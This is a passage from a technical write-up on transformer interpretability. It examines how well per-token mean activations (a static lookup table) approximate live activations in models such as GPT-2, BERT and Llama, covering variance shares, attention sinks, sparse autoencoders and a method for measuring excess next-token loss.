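MAPS also includes a partial check against real activations. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1 8B short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position, both with normal attention and with the head restricted to attending to that position. Even when restricted, the head reads a live vector that earlier layers have built from the prompt. Elhelo and Geva then correlated these live scores across heads with the scores from the fixed vectors.

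| Relation | Correlation, head attends only to the source word | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |

For many relations, then, fixed vectors identify fairly well which heads will carry them out. But the prompts give almost no information about the source word beyond the word itself, so they hardly test what happens when context changes its meaning. The scores are also coarse because they count only whether the target is among the 25 tokens the head promotes most (three for copying). A fixed vector can pass this test and still be too inaccurate to replace the live activation in a running model.

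Researchers also differ in which vector they use. In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) analysed a head that maps objects to categories, such as a burger to food. They used the sum of the raw embedding and the first MLP's output, and report that it gave better results than the raw embedding alone, but give no figures. This sum corresponds to the whole residual stream after a first layer without attention, whereas McDougall and Gould's version corresponds to only the MLP's output.

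### How far up does token identity dominate?

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from five families, including the newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and overall the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the predictions spread over many tokens instead of concentrating on one.

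Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and "only a function of the current token". The deletion experiments support the first claim. If the second layer can't use raw embeddings, the first layer must convert them into something it can use, and swapping the two layers should also fail, which it did. The experiments don't establish the second claim because, as with the first MLP, deleting a layer removes its token-dependent output along with everything else. The second claim is also too strong for these models. Lad and colleagues found that heads in early layers attend strongly to nearby tokens, so some context can enter the first layer's output, even if the effect is small.

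The middle layers' robustness to deletion doesn't mean that a table would work there. Deleting layer 10 keeps the context that layers 1 to 9 have gathered, whereas replacing the whole residual stream after layer 10 with per-token averages discards the context from all ten layers. A network could easily work after the first change but fail after the second.

Another of their experiments suggests that context builds up gradually. They trained linear probes to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, as with "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". A per-token table would make this task impossible because it gives a word the same vector in both sentences. In the live activations, accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked around the middle of the network. Up to that point, a table at a deeper layer would erase more of the distinction. A probe can't show whether later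 layers use the distinction to predict the next token.

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) replaced the vectors for all the tokens in a word with a single vector, such as their average, at a chosen layer. They then ran the remaining layers on the shortened sequence. If the model had already combined the tokens into one stable unit by that layer, accuracy should fall only slightly. The table shows the fall in percentage points on questions that ask for a word given its definition, using only questions the model answered correctly before the change.

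| Depth at which pieces were averaged | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.15 | 23.51 | 12.27 | 24.99 |
| 25% | 4.94 | 16.20 | 8.59 | 5.87 |
| 75% | 2.62 | 31.03 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 10.61 | 0.40 | 1.77 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models often keep "a token-level focus well into intermediate layers". The results fit this better for some models than others. Averaging in Gemma did more damage three quarters of the way through the layers than near the start, while in Llama 3 most of the damage had disappeared by the end of the first quarter.

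The phrase "token-level focus" describes a pooling result, which doesn't establish that a static table would work, because the two methods average over different things. Pooling combines different tokens within one text, while the table combines occurrences of one token across many texts. Damage from pooling shows that neighbouring vectors differ in ways the model uses. If each vector depends on its token alone, the table would do no harm. But the vectors could also depend heavily on context and still differ from each other, in which case the table would do harm too.

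Pooling also shortens the sequence, so part of the damage may be unrelated to meaning. Results for a variant that keeps only the last piece of each word suggest this. At a quarter of the depth, Llama 3 8B lost 94.57 points with this variant, while Qwen 3B lost only 17.89. That gap seems too large to be explained by differences in how the two models combine word pieces.

Comparing vectors with and without surrounding text gives more direct evidence, and from newer models. Busigin and Pinter ran split words in isolation and found a direction in the residual stream that separates those the model reassembles well from those it reassembles badly. They then tested the direction on other words inside Wikipedia sentences. After the third layer of Llama 2 7B, it ranked a well-reassembled word above a badly reassembled one 91% of the time in sentences and 94% of the time in isolation (chance is 50%).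 Across twelve models, each tested at the early depth where it had mostly joined the pieces, the two figures differed by at most 4 percentage points. In deeper layers, the direction stopped transferring to words in sentences as context accumulated.

So at that depth, at least one property of a word's vector is nearly the same with and without a sentence around it. But the vector already includes information from the word's earlier pieces, which a per-token table would average away. The test covers only one direction in Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional space, and the surrounding text could have changed the vector considerably in other directions.

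## How much of the variation does the token account for?

Researchers can measure how close live activations stay to their per-token means by splitting the activations' total variance into a part that the static table keeps and a part that it discards. This measure covers every direction in the vector, and researchers can compute it without changing the model.

### Splitting the variance

The difference between a live activation and the global mean μ is the sum of h − T(v) and T(v) − μ. Squaring this sum and averaging it, with the cross term again vanishing, gives the law of total variance:

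E[‖h − μ‖²] = E[‖T(v) − μ‖²] + E[W(v)].

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the between-token variance, which measures how far the per-token means lie from the global mean. The last term is the average within-token variance, which is also the table's expected squared error. Both averages weight each token by its frequency. The token share is the between-token variance divided by the total variance.

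In the four-occurrence corpus of "bank" and "the", the global mean is (1, 0). The per-token means, (3, 0) and (−1, 0), are each at a distance of 2 from it, so the between-token variance is 4. The within-token variance is 1 for "bank" and 0 for "the", an average of 0.5. The total variance is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the table accounts for 4 of this, or 89%.

The share depends on the corpus as well as the model. If "the" occurs 38 times and "bank" twice, the share rises to 94%, even though the vectors for each word are unchanged.

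A high share doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same with the table in place. Suppose a later head reads only the second coordinate. The table sets that coordinate to 0 for "bank" in both contexts, so the head loses everything it used, even though the table explains 89% of the variance. If a later component reads Mh for some matrix M, the relevant share is the share of variance explained in Mh, which can be very different from the share in h.

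Small models trained on artificial data are a more realistic case. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of rolls from biased dice, using one die per sequence. In long sequences, the vectors at some layers were close to a sum of three parts: a global mean, a vector for the die and a vector for the latest roll. The next roll depends only on the die, but a per-token table keeps the vector for the latest roll and averages away most of the vector for the die. Later layers would have to infer the die again from the individual rolls, no matter how much of the variation the token accounted for.

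### How the share changes with depth

*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) computed this split for the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The models ran on 739,106 sentences from a corpus of books, which gave about 12 million vectors per layer for about 24,000 distinct tokens. In all six models, the token accounted for a smaller share of the variance in deeper layers.

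In GPT-2, the variance between per-token means grew from layer to layer until the last one, but the variance among occurrences of the same token grew faster. The token's share of the variance can therefore fall without the model erasing the token's identity.

The overall share also hides large differences between tokens. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split each token's mean squared length into the squared length of its mean vector and its within-token variance. These are some of their values for the sixth layer of BERT base:

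| Token | Occurrences | Mean squared length | Squared length of the mean | Within-token variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 94,718 | 441.0 | 273.9 | 167.1 |
| once | 5,022 | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
| jeans | 727 | 500.3 | 406.6 | 93.7 |
| winked | 229 | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |

A table would make about three times as much squared error on "once" as on "winked". The mean squared lengths are similar because BERT normalises the output of each layer, so a token with a shorter mean must have a larger variance. This trade-off is much weaker in GPT-2, which normalises the inputs to its sublayers instead. In all the models, though, frequent tokens tended to vary more, so a table fits common words worse than rare ones.

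Rare tokens appear more stable than they are, because a mean computed from n occurrences lies closer to those occurrences than the true mean does. The measured variance is therefore on average only W(v)(1 − 1/n). Yamagiwa and Shimodaira limited the comparison across layers to tokens with 10 to 100,000 occurrences, which keeps the underestimate to 10% or less. A researcher who includes rarer tokens should compute the means on one half of the corpus and the errors on the other.

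### When a few coordinates dominate

Adler and colleagues measured the token share in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B on two million tokens of web text. They used the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which cover about two thirds of the positions in a text. They computed both a raw share and a standardised share. The raw share is the one defined above, in which coordinates with large variance count for more. The standardised share is the average of the shares of the individual coordinates, so all coordinates count equally. For "bank" and "the", the first coordinate has a share of 1 and the second a share of 0, so the standardised share is 1/2, while the raw share is 8/9.

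In GPT-2, the two measures differ greatly at the model's input, where the raw share was 0.40 and the standardised share 0.90. No layer has run at that point, so all the within-token variance must come from the position vectors. The raw share is therefore low because a few coordinates vary strongly with position, not because of context. Both shares fell with depth, and the standardised share was about 0.25 by layer 11.

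Gemma-2 uses rotary position embeddings, so the share is exactly 1 at the input. The standardised share was 0.85 early in the network and fell to about 0.15 in the deep layers. Here the large coordinates had the opposite effect and raised the raw share. After four layers, the raw share was 0.52 and the standardised share was 0.32, because the coordinates with the most variance differed between tokens.

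Adding a third coordinate to the "bank" example, without changing the original two, can reproduce both effects. If the new coordinate is 10 in one context of each word and −10 in the other, it adds 100 to the within-token variance, and the raw share drops from 89% to 4%. If the new coordinate is instead 10 for "bank" and −10 for "the", it adds 100 to the between-token variance, and the raw share rises to more than 99%.

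Adler and colleagues found that 10 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 25 of Gemma-2's 2,304 had a typical size across the per-token means that was more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. A coordinate 15 times as large as another contributes 225 times as much to a vector's squared length.

Some of this size comes from a constant that all tokens share, which centring removes. The variance share already subtracts the global mean, but measures based on raw lengths or cosines do not. For example, adding 10 to the first coordinate of every vector for "bank" and "the" leaves the variance share at 89% but raises the table's share of the raw squared length to 99.6%, even though the table is no more accurate. The shared part is large in GPT-2. After the last layer, the average of the per-token means had a length of 379, while the individual means were on average only 115 away from it.

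Whitening goes further than standardising. It rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, including directions that combine several coordinates. The share then becomes

trace(Σ⁻¹ΣB) / d,

where Σ is the total covariance matrix, ΣB is the covariance of the per-token means and d is the number of coordinates. Unlike the standardised share, this value stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Its drawback is that directions with almost no variance count as much as all the others, and estimating them well takes a lot of data.

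Researchers can also exclude the large coordinates, but this may hide errors that matter, because layer normalisation makes an error in one very large coordinate rescale all the others. Adler and colleagues predicted per-token means through all of GPT-2. Fixing the large coordinates at their corpus values raised the similarity between predicted and true means at the last layer from 0.76 to 0.84. A table that reproduced those coordinates badly could likewise distort the next layer's whole input.

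The first position in a text can also distort the share. It often acts as an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever the text, and earlier work cited by Adler and colleagues links these sinks to very large activations. Suppose each text has 512 positions, the token share among all positions but the first is 30%, and the vector at the first position lies 50 times as far from the mean of the others as they typically do. If a start marker always occupies the first position, the extra variance lies between tokens, and the share rises to 88%. Without a marker, ordinary tokens occupy that position, so the extra variance lies within tokens and the share falls to about 5%. Leaving the first position out and reporting it separately is safer.

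Adler and colleagues conclude that a token's occurrences cluster around its mean tightly enough for their purposes. They found a small Jensen gap between the normalised mean and the average of the normalised live vectors. The gap is almost entirely a difference in length, of roughly 10–28%. Since normalised vectors all have about the same length, a gap of this size implies an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 to 0.90 between a live vector and its token's mean. That is close enough to predict averages well, but an individual occurrence can still be some way from its table entry, and part of the similarity comes from the direction that all tokens share.

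### Why one study found less than 5%

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) reports that a static embedding explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. This figure comes from a different measure and doesn't contradict the shares above, although it seems to rule out a static table.

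Ethayarajh collected a word's vectors from at least five contexts and stacked them into a matrix with one row per occurrence. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of that matrix, in decreasing order, then the maximum explainable variance is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

One measure is the fraction of the variation in a word's vectors that lies along the single best direction, the first principal component. Since vectors of unrelated words also share a direction, the same fraction was computed for randomly chosen words and subtracted. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the fraction was about 30% before this subtraction.

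The measure is computed for one word at a time, so it doesn't depend on how far apart different words are. Suppose a word's occurrences form a tiny, round cluster far from every other word's. A table entry would fit them almost perfectly. But once the word's mean has been subtracted, no direction within the cluster stands out, so the first principal component explains almost nothing. For "bank", the deviations (0, 1) and (0, −1) lie on one line, so a single component explains all of them, since its coefficient can differ at each occurrence. The table explains none of them, because its entry is the same every time.

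The formula as printed doesn't subtract the word's mean. If the mean was left in, the fraction is an upper limit on how much of the squared length a fixed vector can capture, as Ethayarajh intends. But he also found that random pairs of words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. One shared direction should then account for roughly 60% of the squared length or more, unless a few unusually long vectors dominate, and his figure is only half that. This suggests that the calculation removed the mean at some stage. If so, the fraction describes how the variation that a table discards is spread across directions, not how large it is.

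Subtracting the baseline also produces negative values for the many words whose unadjusted fraction was below the baseline, and a share of variance can't be negative.

Another of his measures can be converted into a token share. Self-similarity, s, is the average cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word, and the baseline, b, is the average for random words. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2cos, and its average over independent draws is twice the variance. So 1 − s is the within-token variance of the normalised vectors, 1 − b is their total variance, and

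token share = (s − b) / (1 − b),

provided that both averages weight words by frequency. Ethayarajh reports s − b without dividing by 1 − b. With b = 0.6, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a token share of one half. In GPT-2's last layer, b is almost 1, so the difference has to be close to zero. He takes this to mean that the vectors there are almost entirely specific to their contexts, but with s = 0.995 and b = 0.99 the token share would still be one half.

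His comparison between words is more reliable. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh infers that a word's vectors vary mainly because its contexts vary, and less because it has several senses. This fits the large variance of "once" in BERT.

### Token lookups in sparse autoencoders

A different kind of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a learned set of thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for something meaningful. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a published set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

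They therefore added a lookup table, so that the reconstruction becomes

ĥ = (sum of active features) + (constant) + L(v),

where L(v) is a learned vector for the current token. They started L(v) from an isolated pass and trained it together with the features. Under squared error, the best L(v) for a fixed set of features is the average of whatever the features and the constant leave unexplained at occurrences of v. If there were no features, the constant plus L(v) would be the per-token mean.

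At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the autoencoders with a lookup table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several autoencoders, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. With the lookup table, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The sample is small, but the ratings fit the idea that the table represents the token's part of the activation, so the features can represent context instead.

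Token identity therefore still makes up a substantial part of the activation two thirds of the way through GPT-2. The number of token features overstates the size of that part, though, because training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing whatever occurs most often, which includes common tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which is about replacing single-token training with training on longer chunks of text, reports the same leaning towards surface-level features in more recent autoencoders.

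Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce when the model processes them alone. In every model and layer they tested, each final vector was very similar to that of some single token, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest. They don't mention subtracting the mean shared by all the vectors. That mean raises every similarity, so the ranking is better evidence than the similarities themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, the lookup table also reduced the loss added by the autoencoder at all three layers tested, but the autoencoder's features were always present to supply the context that a static table lacks.

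## What does the table leave out?

The within-token deviation can contain several kinds of context that an early layer adds, including the other pieces of a split word, the previous token's identity, the token's position in the text, and the sense of an ambiguous word. A model may rely heavily on one kind and hardly at all on another.

### Four kinds of context

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and "Aliens" into "Al" and "iens". A static table has only one entry for "iens", so if it replaces the whole stream, the last token of both words gets the same vector. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), which is about adding new tokens to a vocabulary, describes the same problem with "the", which is part of both "they" and "either". The activation for "the" differs between the two words, so the paper's method needs a rule for reducing several vectors to one.

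Busigin and Pinter's copying experiment measured how much the other piece of a split word matters in Llama 2 7B. One pair was "poor", split into "po" and "or", and "error", split into "err" and "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well (a similarity of 0.91 to the unsplit word) and "error" badly (0.48). Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the first word to the second closed 53% of the gap between the altered run and a normal run of the first word. On a similar measure, the figure was 50.8% for split words and 6.2% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Discarding this context should therefore harm word pieces more than whole words.

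What is lost also depends on the table's depth. Llama 2 only starts to combine the pieces in its second layer, so a whole-stream table after the first layer should leave that process largely intact. A table after the second layer would delete the result. Across the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, combining the pieces took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary positions and 5 to 10 in models with learned position vectors like GPT-2's.

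Whole words can also carry information about their neighbours. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into many simple parts. Some parts of the attention weights attend to the previous token, and others, in an early layer, together detect "it" with a form of "to be". The vector for "is" can therefore differ between "it is raining" and "the road is wet", but a table stores one vector for both.

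The simplest thing the table leaves out is position. If a sentence appears at both the start and the end of a long document, GPT-2 gives its tokens different vectors in the two places before the first layer.

Whether a model can infer a word's sense depends on where the clue is. In "the river bank", the previous token settles the meaning of "bank". In "they rowed down the river and tied up at the bank", the clue is several words back. In "the bank by the river", the clue comes after "bank". The causal mask hides later words, so no layer can add the river sense to "bank", and the table loses nothing by leaving it out. Judging by Lad and colleagues' probes, a table after the first layer probably discards only a small part of the information about word sense.

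### How GPT-2's first layer chooses its context

Kamoda and colleagues worked out where GPT-2's first attention layer attends using only the model's weights. Layer normalisation divides the input at position i, the token embedding eᵢ plus the position vector pᵢ, by its standard deviation σᵢ. Its other steps are linear or add a constant, so each head's weights can absorb them. If W combines a head's query and key matrices and b comes from its query bias, the score between positions i and j, before the usual scaling, is

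(eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ) / σⱼ.

The key bias drops out because it adds the same amount to every score from position i, which doesn't change the softmax. The separation isn't perfect because σ depends on both the token and its position, but each of the six terms has a clear role.

| Term | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼ | Both tokens | Favours related tokens, including pieces of the same word |
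| pᵢWpⱼ | Both positions | Favours nearby positions, with a wave-like pattern |
| b·pⱼ | Earlier position | Mostly rises with j, which favours recent positions |
| b·eⱼ | Earlier token | Favours certain tokens whatever the current one is; in several heads, rarer ones |
| pᵢWeⱼ, eᵢWpⱼ | One token and one position | Smaller contributions |

Together, the two purely positional terms concentrate attention on the last few positions. On real text, head 7 (in Kamoda and colleagues' numbering) showed nearly the pattern these terms predict. Head 1 did not, because its token term dominates and favours earlier copies of the current token.

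Head 7's token term helps to join word pieces. When the current token is "iens", "sap" scores highest in the whole vocabulary and "Al" second highest. When it is "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Averaged over current tokens, the head's scores identified the tokens that often come just before the current one with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Head 1's AUROC was 0.40.

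Attention needs both the token term and the positional terms to join the pieces of a word. The token term alone would also favour a "sap" 300 tokens back, and the positional terms alone would favour any neighbour. Together they let GPT-2 move information about "sap" to "iens" in its first layer. A table that replaces the whole stream after that layer discards whatever information was moved.

The weights show where a head attends, but not how much later layers depend on its output. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a model should join word pieces selectively, since most neighbouring tokens are separate words, and their analysis doesn't explain how GPT-2 does this. In models with learned positions, joining takes 5 to 10 layers, which suggests that the first layer only starts the process.

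### What losing position costs

Adler and colleagues removed some position information from GPT-2 Small while leaving other context in place. They identified five heads, four in the second layer and one in the third, whose outputs for the same token vary mainly with its position. A fixed linear function of the position vector accounts for 61–67% of that variation.

Three of these heads attend mostly to the start marker, which has the same vector in every text. Their output still varies because the weight they put on the marker changes smoothly with the current position. Suppose the marker contributes a vector s, and a head gives it a weight of 0.9 at position 10 and 0.6 at position 150. The head then adds 0.9s at position 10 and 0.6s at position 150, and later layers can use this difference to distinguish the two positions.

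The five heads write this signal mostly into directions that the original position vectors don't use. Adler and colleagues found a 20-dimensional subspace containing 88% of the variance in the heads' combined positional output. Removing it from what the heads wrote raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 for removing it from other heads in the second layer and 0.0011 for removing a random subspace of the same size. GPT-2's original position vectors stayed in the residual stream, so later layers must use the second copy.

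A table that replaced the whole residual stream after the third layer would remove both copies and probably hurt the model's performance more. Adler and colleagues found no such group of early heads in Gemma-2, which uses rotary position embeddings.

The increase in loss depended on what the model had to predict:

| Next token | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Inside a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
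| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 |

This position signal therefore seems to help with numbers and with moving on to the next word, but not with completing split words.

The overall average increase in loss, 0.0117 nats, is small, but it doesn't show how the damage is distributed. The average would be the same if every prediction got worse by 0.0117 nats, or if 1% of predictions got worse by 1.17 nats and the rest didn't change. In the second case, the probability of the correct token would fall by more than two thirds in the affected predictions. Improvements can also cancel some of the damage in the average, as those on continuations of words did here.

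Words split into several tokens are one place where losses are likely to be concentrated. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible next words such as "technology". But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. A table that removes information about the preceding token could cause the same error at many split words without changing most other predictions.

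A different change to GPT-2 damaged its predictions unevenly. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually removed layer normalisation while continuing to train the model. On one test set, this raised the largest version's median loss only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its mean loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because the altered model failed on a few unusual sequences. Reporting the median, the worst predictions and separate figures for numbers, word pieces and whole words would help show whether a static table also causes uneven damage.

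### The first position

The vector at the first position of a text is often unlike the vectors at other positions. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares models with and without a gate that regulates attention output. In an ungated model, one coordinate at the first token reached 17,536, while the largest value in the gated version was 378.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found such large values at the first position in nearly all the models it tested, regardless of which token was there. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that the feed-forward layers amplify.

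The first position is also the usual attention sink. Adler and colleagues report that when it held a start marker, it received 40% of all attention in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B, 49% in Qwen-3 14B and 65% in two Llama 3 models.

In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues trace this partly to the first position vector, whose coordinates have an unusually large variance. Its positional score is negative before normalisation. Normalisation divides the score by a large standard deviation, which brings it close to zero and can make it higher than the negative scores of other positions. In long texts, some heads still give higher scores to nearby tokens.

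Averaging the first position with later occurrences of the same token makes the table wrong for both. Suppose "The" occurs 100 times, once at the start of a text, and one coordinate is 3,000 there and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 30, so the table gives the first position 30 instead of 3,000, which may stop it working as an attention sink, and gives the other 99 occurrences 30 instead of 0. If GPT-2's other 767 coordinates have a typical size of 1, the extra 30 makes the vector at those 99 occurrences about 47% longer, and layer normalisation then shrinks all the other coordinates by about a third.

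Researchers avoid this by treating the first position separately. Adler and colleagues start every text with a marker and give the first position its own entry, which they get by running the model once on the marker alone. When Baroni and colleagues estimated a typical standard deviation for GPT-2's vectors, they left out the first position and every end-of-text token because these had consistently higher variance. Excluding the token as well as the position is sensible because the token often separates documents too.

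If texts begin with ordinary words, a second table can cover the first position exactly. A first token has no earlier context, so running the model once on each token alone gives its entry. The second table doubles the total size but requires no corpus.

Whether other tokens need similar treatment may depend on the model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that full stops and newlines can develop large activations much as the first token does. In Llama-3.2 3B, Adler and colleagues found that tokens at phrase and sentence boundaries received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words, but had about the same median size in the unusually large coordinates (0.71, against 0.73 for content words). A researcher can check a model by plotting the vector lengths for each token. If a newline has a few very long vectors among many ordinary ones, its mean will represent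 neither group well.

### Refining the table to find what is missing

When a per-token table increases the loss, a researcher can find out which context was missing by restoring one kind at a time. Let c be some extra information, such as the position or the previous token, and let

T(v, c) = E[h | token = v, context feature = c].

For "bank", this means separate entries after "river" and after "the". The law of total variance gives

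E[‖h − T(v)‖²] = E[‖h − T(v, c)‖²] + E[‖T(v, c) − T(v)‖²].

With exact means, the refined table never has a larger squared error than the original. The next-token loss can still rise, but if it falls sharply, c probably contains information the later layers depend on.

These invented figures show how the comparison might work for a whole-stream table in GPT-2:

| Table conditioned on | Excess loss (nats) |
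|---|---|
| Token | 0.30 |
| Token and position | 0.25 |
| Token and previous token | 0.10 |

Here the previous token recovers two thirds of the loss, and position recovers only a sixth. If most of the previous token's recovery is on word pieces, the original table mainly lost information about split words. If the recovery is spread over whole words, the later layers probably use the previous token more generally. The gains from different refinements may overlap, so adding them can count the same information twice.

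The remaining 0.10 nats could come from earlier context, or from averages that later layers handle badly. Conditioning on only the previous token would also miss the first piece of a three-piece word at the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces of longer words pass information to the last one.

A control can rule out the larger number of entries as the cause of the improvement. For each occurrence of "bank", the researcher replaces the real previous token with the token before another randomly chosen "bank", then builds the table the same way. This preserves the number and frequency of the entries but breaks their connection to the text, so this table should do no better than the per-token table on new text.

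Refinement quickly becomes expensive. For GPT-2 Small, with four bytes per number, complete tables would have these sizes:

| Table | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 50,257 | 154 MB |
| Token and position | 51 million | 158 GB |
| Token and previous token | 2.5 billion | 7.8 TB |

Most pairs of tokens never occur next to each other, so a table of pairs can leave them out. The larger problem is getting enough data to estimate the remaining entries. For a given token, let B be the variance that the previous token explains and R the variance that remains. The original table's error is B + R, while a pair's entry averaged from n occurrences has an expected error of R(1 + 1/n). Using pairs therefore reduces the error only if nB > R. If the previous token explains a fifth of a token's variance, an entry needs more than four occurrences to improve on the original table.

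Adler and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how much attention one token pays to another anywhere earlier in the text. They used only the 1,000 most frequent tokens and ignored pairs with fewer than 20 examples. In GPT-2, this removed 53% of the pairs but only 3% of the attention. They estimated that keeping the same amount of data per pair would require about four times as much text for 2,000 tokens and 15 to 20 times as much for 4,000. A table for adjacent tokens would need still more text, because a given pair is less likely to be adjacent than to occur somewhere in the same text. A practical version would use the pair's entry when it has enough examples and the ordinary per-token mean otherwise.

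A cheaper option is to add a correction to each per-token vector, for example

T(v) + P(i),

where P(i) depends only on position. This takes 1,024 extra vectors in GPT-2 instead of 51 million entries. At the model's input, which is itself such a sum, it can be exact. Deeper in the network, P can be a smooth curve. Adler and colleagues described the positional output of their heads with just 11 coefficients per coordinate.

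The sum T(v) + U(u) adds a vector for the previous token u to the vector for the current token v, and needs only two ordinary-sized tables. It can record that "iens" followed "sap", but it may not reproduce the vector for "sapiens", because the MLPs combine word pieces nonlinearly. If the full table of pairs does much better than this sum on words split into several tokens, the later layers need the combined word as well as a record of the previous piece.

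## How is the table built and its cost in next-token loss measured?

A researcher builds the table in one pass over a set of documents. Measuring how much the table raises next-token loss takes two passes over a different set of documents, one with the intact model and one with the table in place. The steps are the same for a plain per-token table and for one that also conditions on position or the previous token.

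1. Choose a site, such as the first MLP's output or the residual stream after layer k. Choose a window length and begin every window with the start marker.
2. Divide the documents into a building set and a test set.
3. Run the model on the building set as far as the chosen site. At each position after the first, add the live activation h to a running sum S(v) for the token v at that position, and add one to that token's count n(v).
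4. Set T(v) = S(v)/n(v). Give the first position its own entry by running the model once on the start marker alone.
5. Choose a fallback vector for tokens with few or no occurrences.
6. Run the intact model on the test set and record the loss at every position.
7. Run it again on the same windows with the table's vector in place of h at every position, and record the losses.
8. Subtract the first loss from the second at each position, then average the differences.

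Both sets need the same window length because a token has more context near the end of a long window than near the start, and its mean activation averages over all the positions where it appears. Adler and colleagues cut their text into windows of 512 tokens.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give a version of step 3 that never stores individual activations. For each token it keeps the count k, the mean so far u and the mean squared length so far q. A new activation x changes the last two to

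u + (x − u)/(k + 1) and q + (‖x‖² − q)/(k + 1).

The within-token variance is q − ‖u‖², so the same pass also measures how well each entry fits. These sums need higher precision than the model usually runs in. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a running sum of ones would stop at 256.

The first position may not always need its own entry. When Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation from GPT-2, the vector there no longer had an unusual length. But computing the entry takes only one run of the model, so there is little reason to leave it out.

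The code can be checked against cases with known answers. Replacing each live activation with itself must give an excess loss of zero. A table for the first MLP's output in Pythia must also give zero if every token in the test has an entry, because that output depends only on the token. The loss at the first position must not change in any model. One bug to look for is a lookup that is off by one position, because a table indexed by the next token gives the model the token it is supposed to predict.

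### Why the test documents must be different

A mean lies closer to the occurrences that went into it than to new ones. Suppose a token's entry averages n independent occurrences, each with within-token variance W. An occurrence from the building text makes up 1/n of its own entry. Its deviation from that entry is (1 − 1/n) times its own deviation from the true mean, minus 1/n times the deviations of the other n − 1 occurrences. The expected squared error is therefore

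(1 − 1/n)²W + (n − 1)W/n² = W(1 − 1/n).

On fresh text, the expected error is W(1 + 1/n) instead.

| Occurrences in the mean | Expected error on the table's own text | Expected error on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2W |
| 2 | 0.5W | 1.5W |
| 10 | 0.9W | 1.1W |
| 100 | 0.99W | 1.01W |

With one occurrence, the entry is the live activation, so the replacement changes nothing and the test is void at that position.

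Suppose a researcher builds and tests a table on one article of 1,000 tokens, and 300 of those positions hold a token that appears nowhere else in the article. Then 30% of the vectors keep their original values, including all their context, and later heads can copy that context to other positions. These 300 positions probably include a disproportionate number of names and technical terms, which are often the most important tokens for predicting later text.

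The bias can be large. The two occurrences of "bank" in the four-occurrence corpus have an average squared error of 1 around their own mean. If they were a sample from a larger corpus, we would estimate a true variance of 2 and an average squared error of 3 on a new occurrence.

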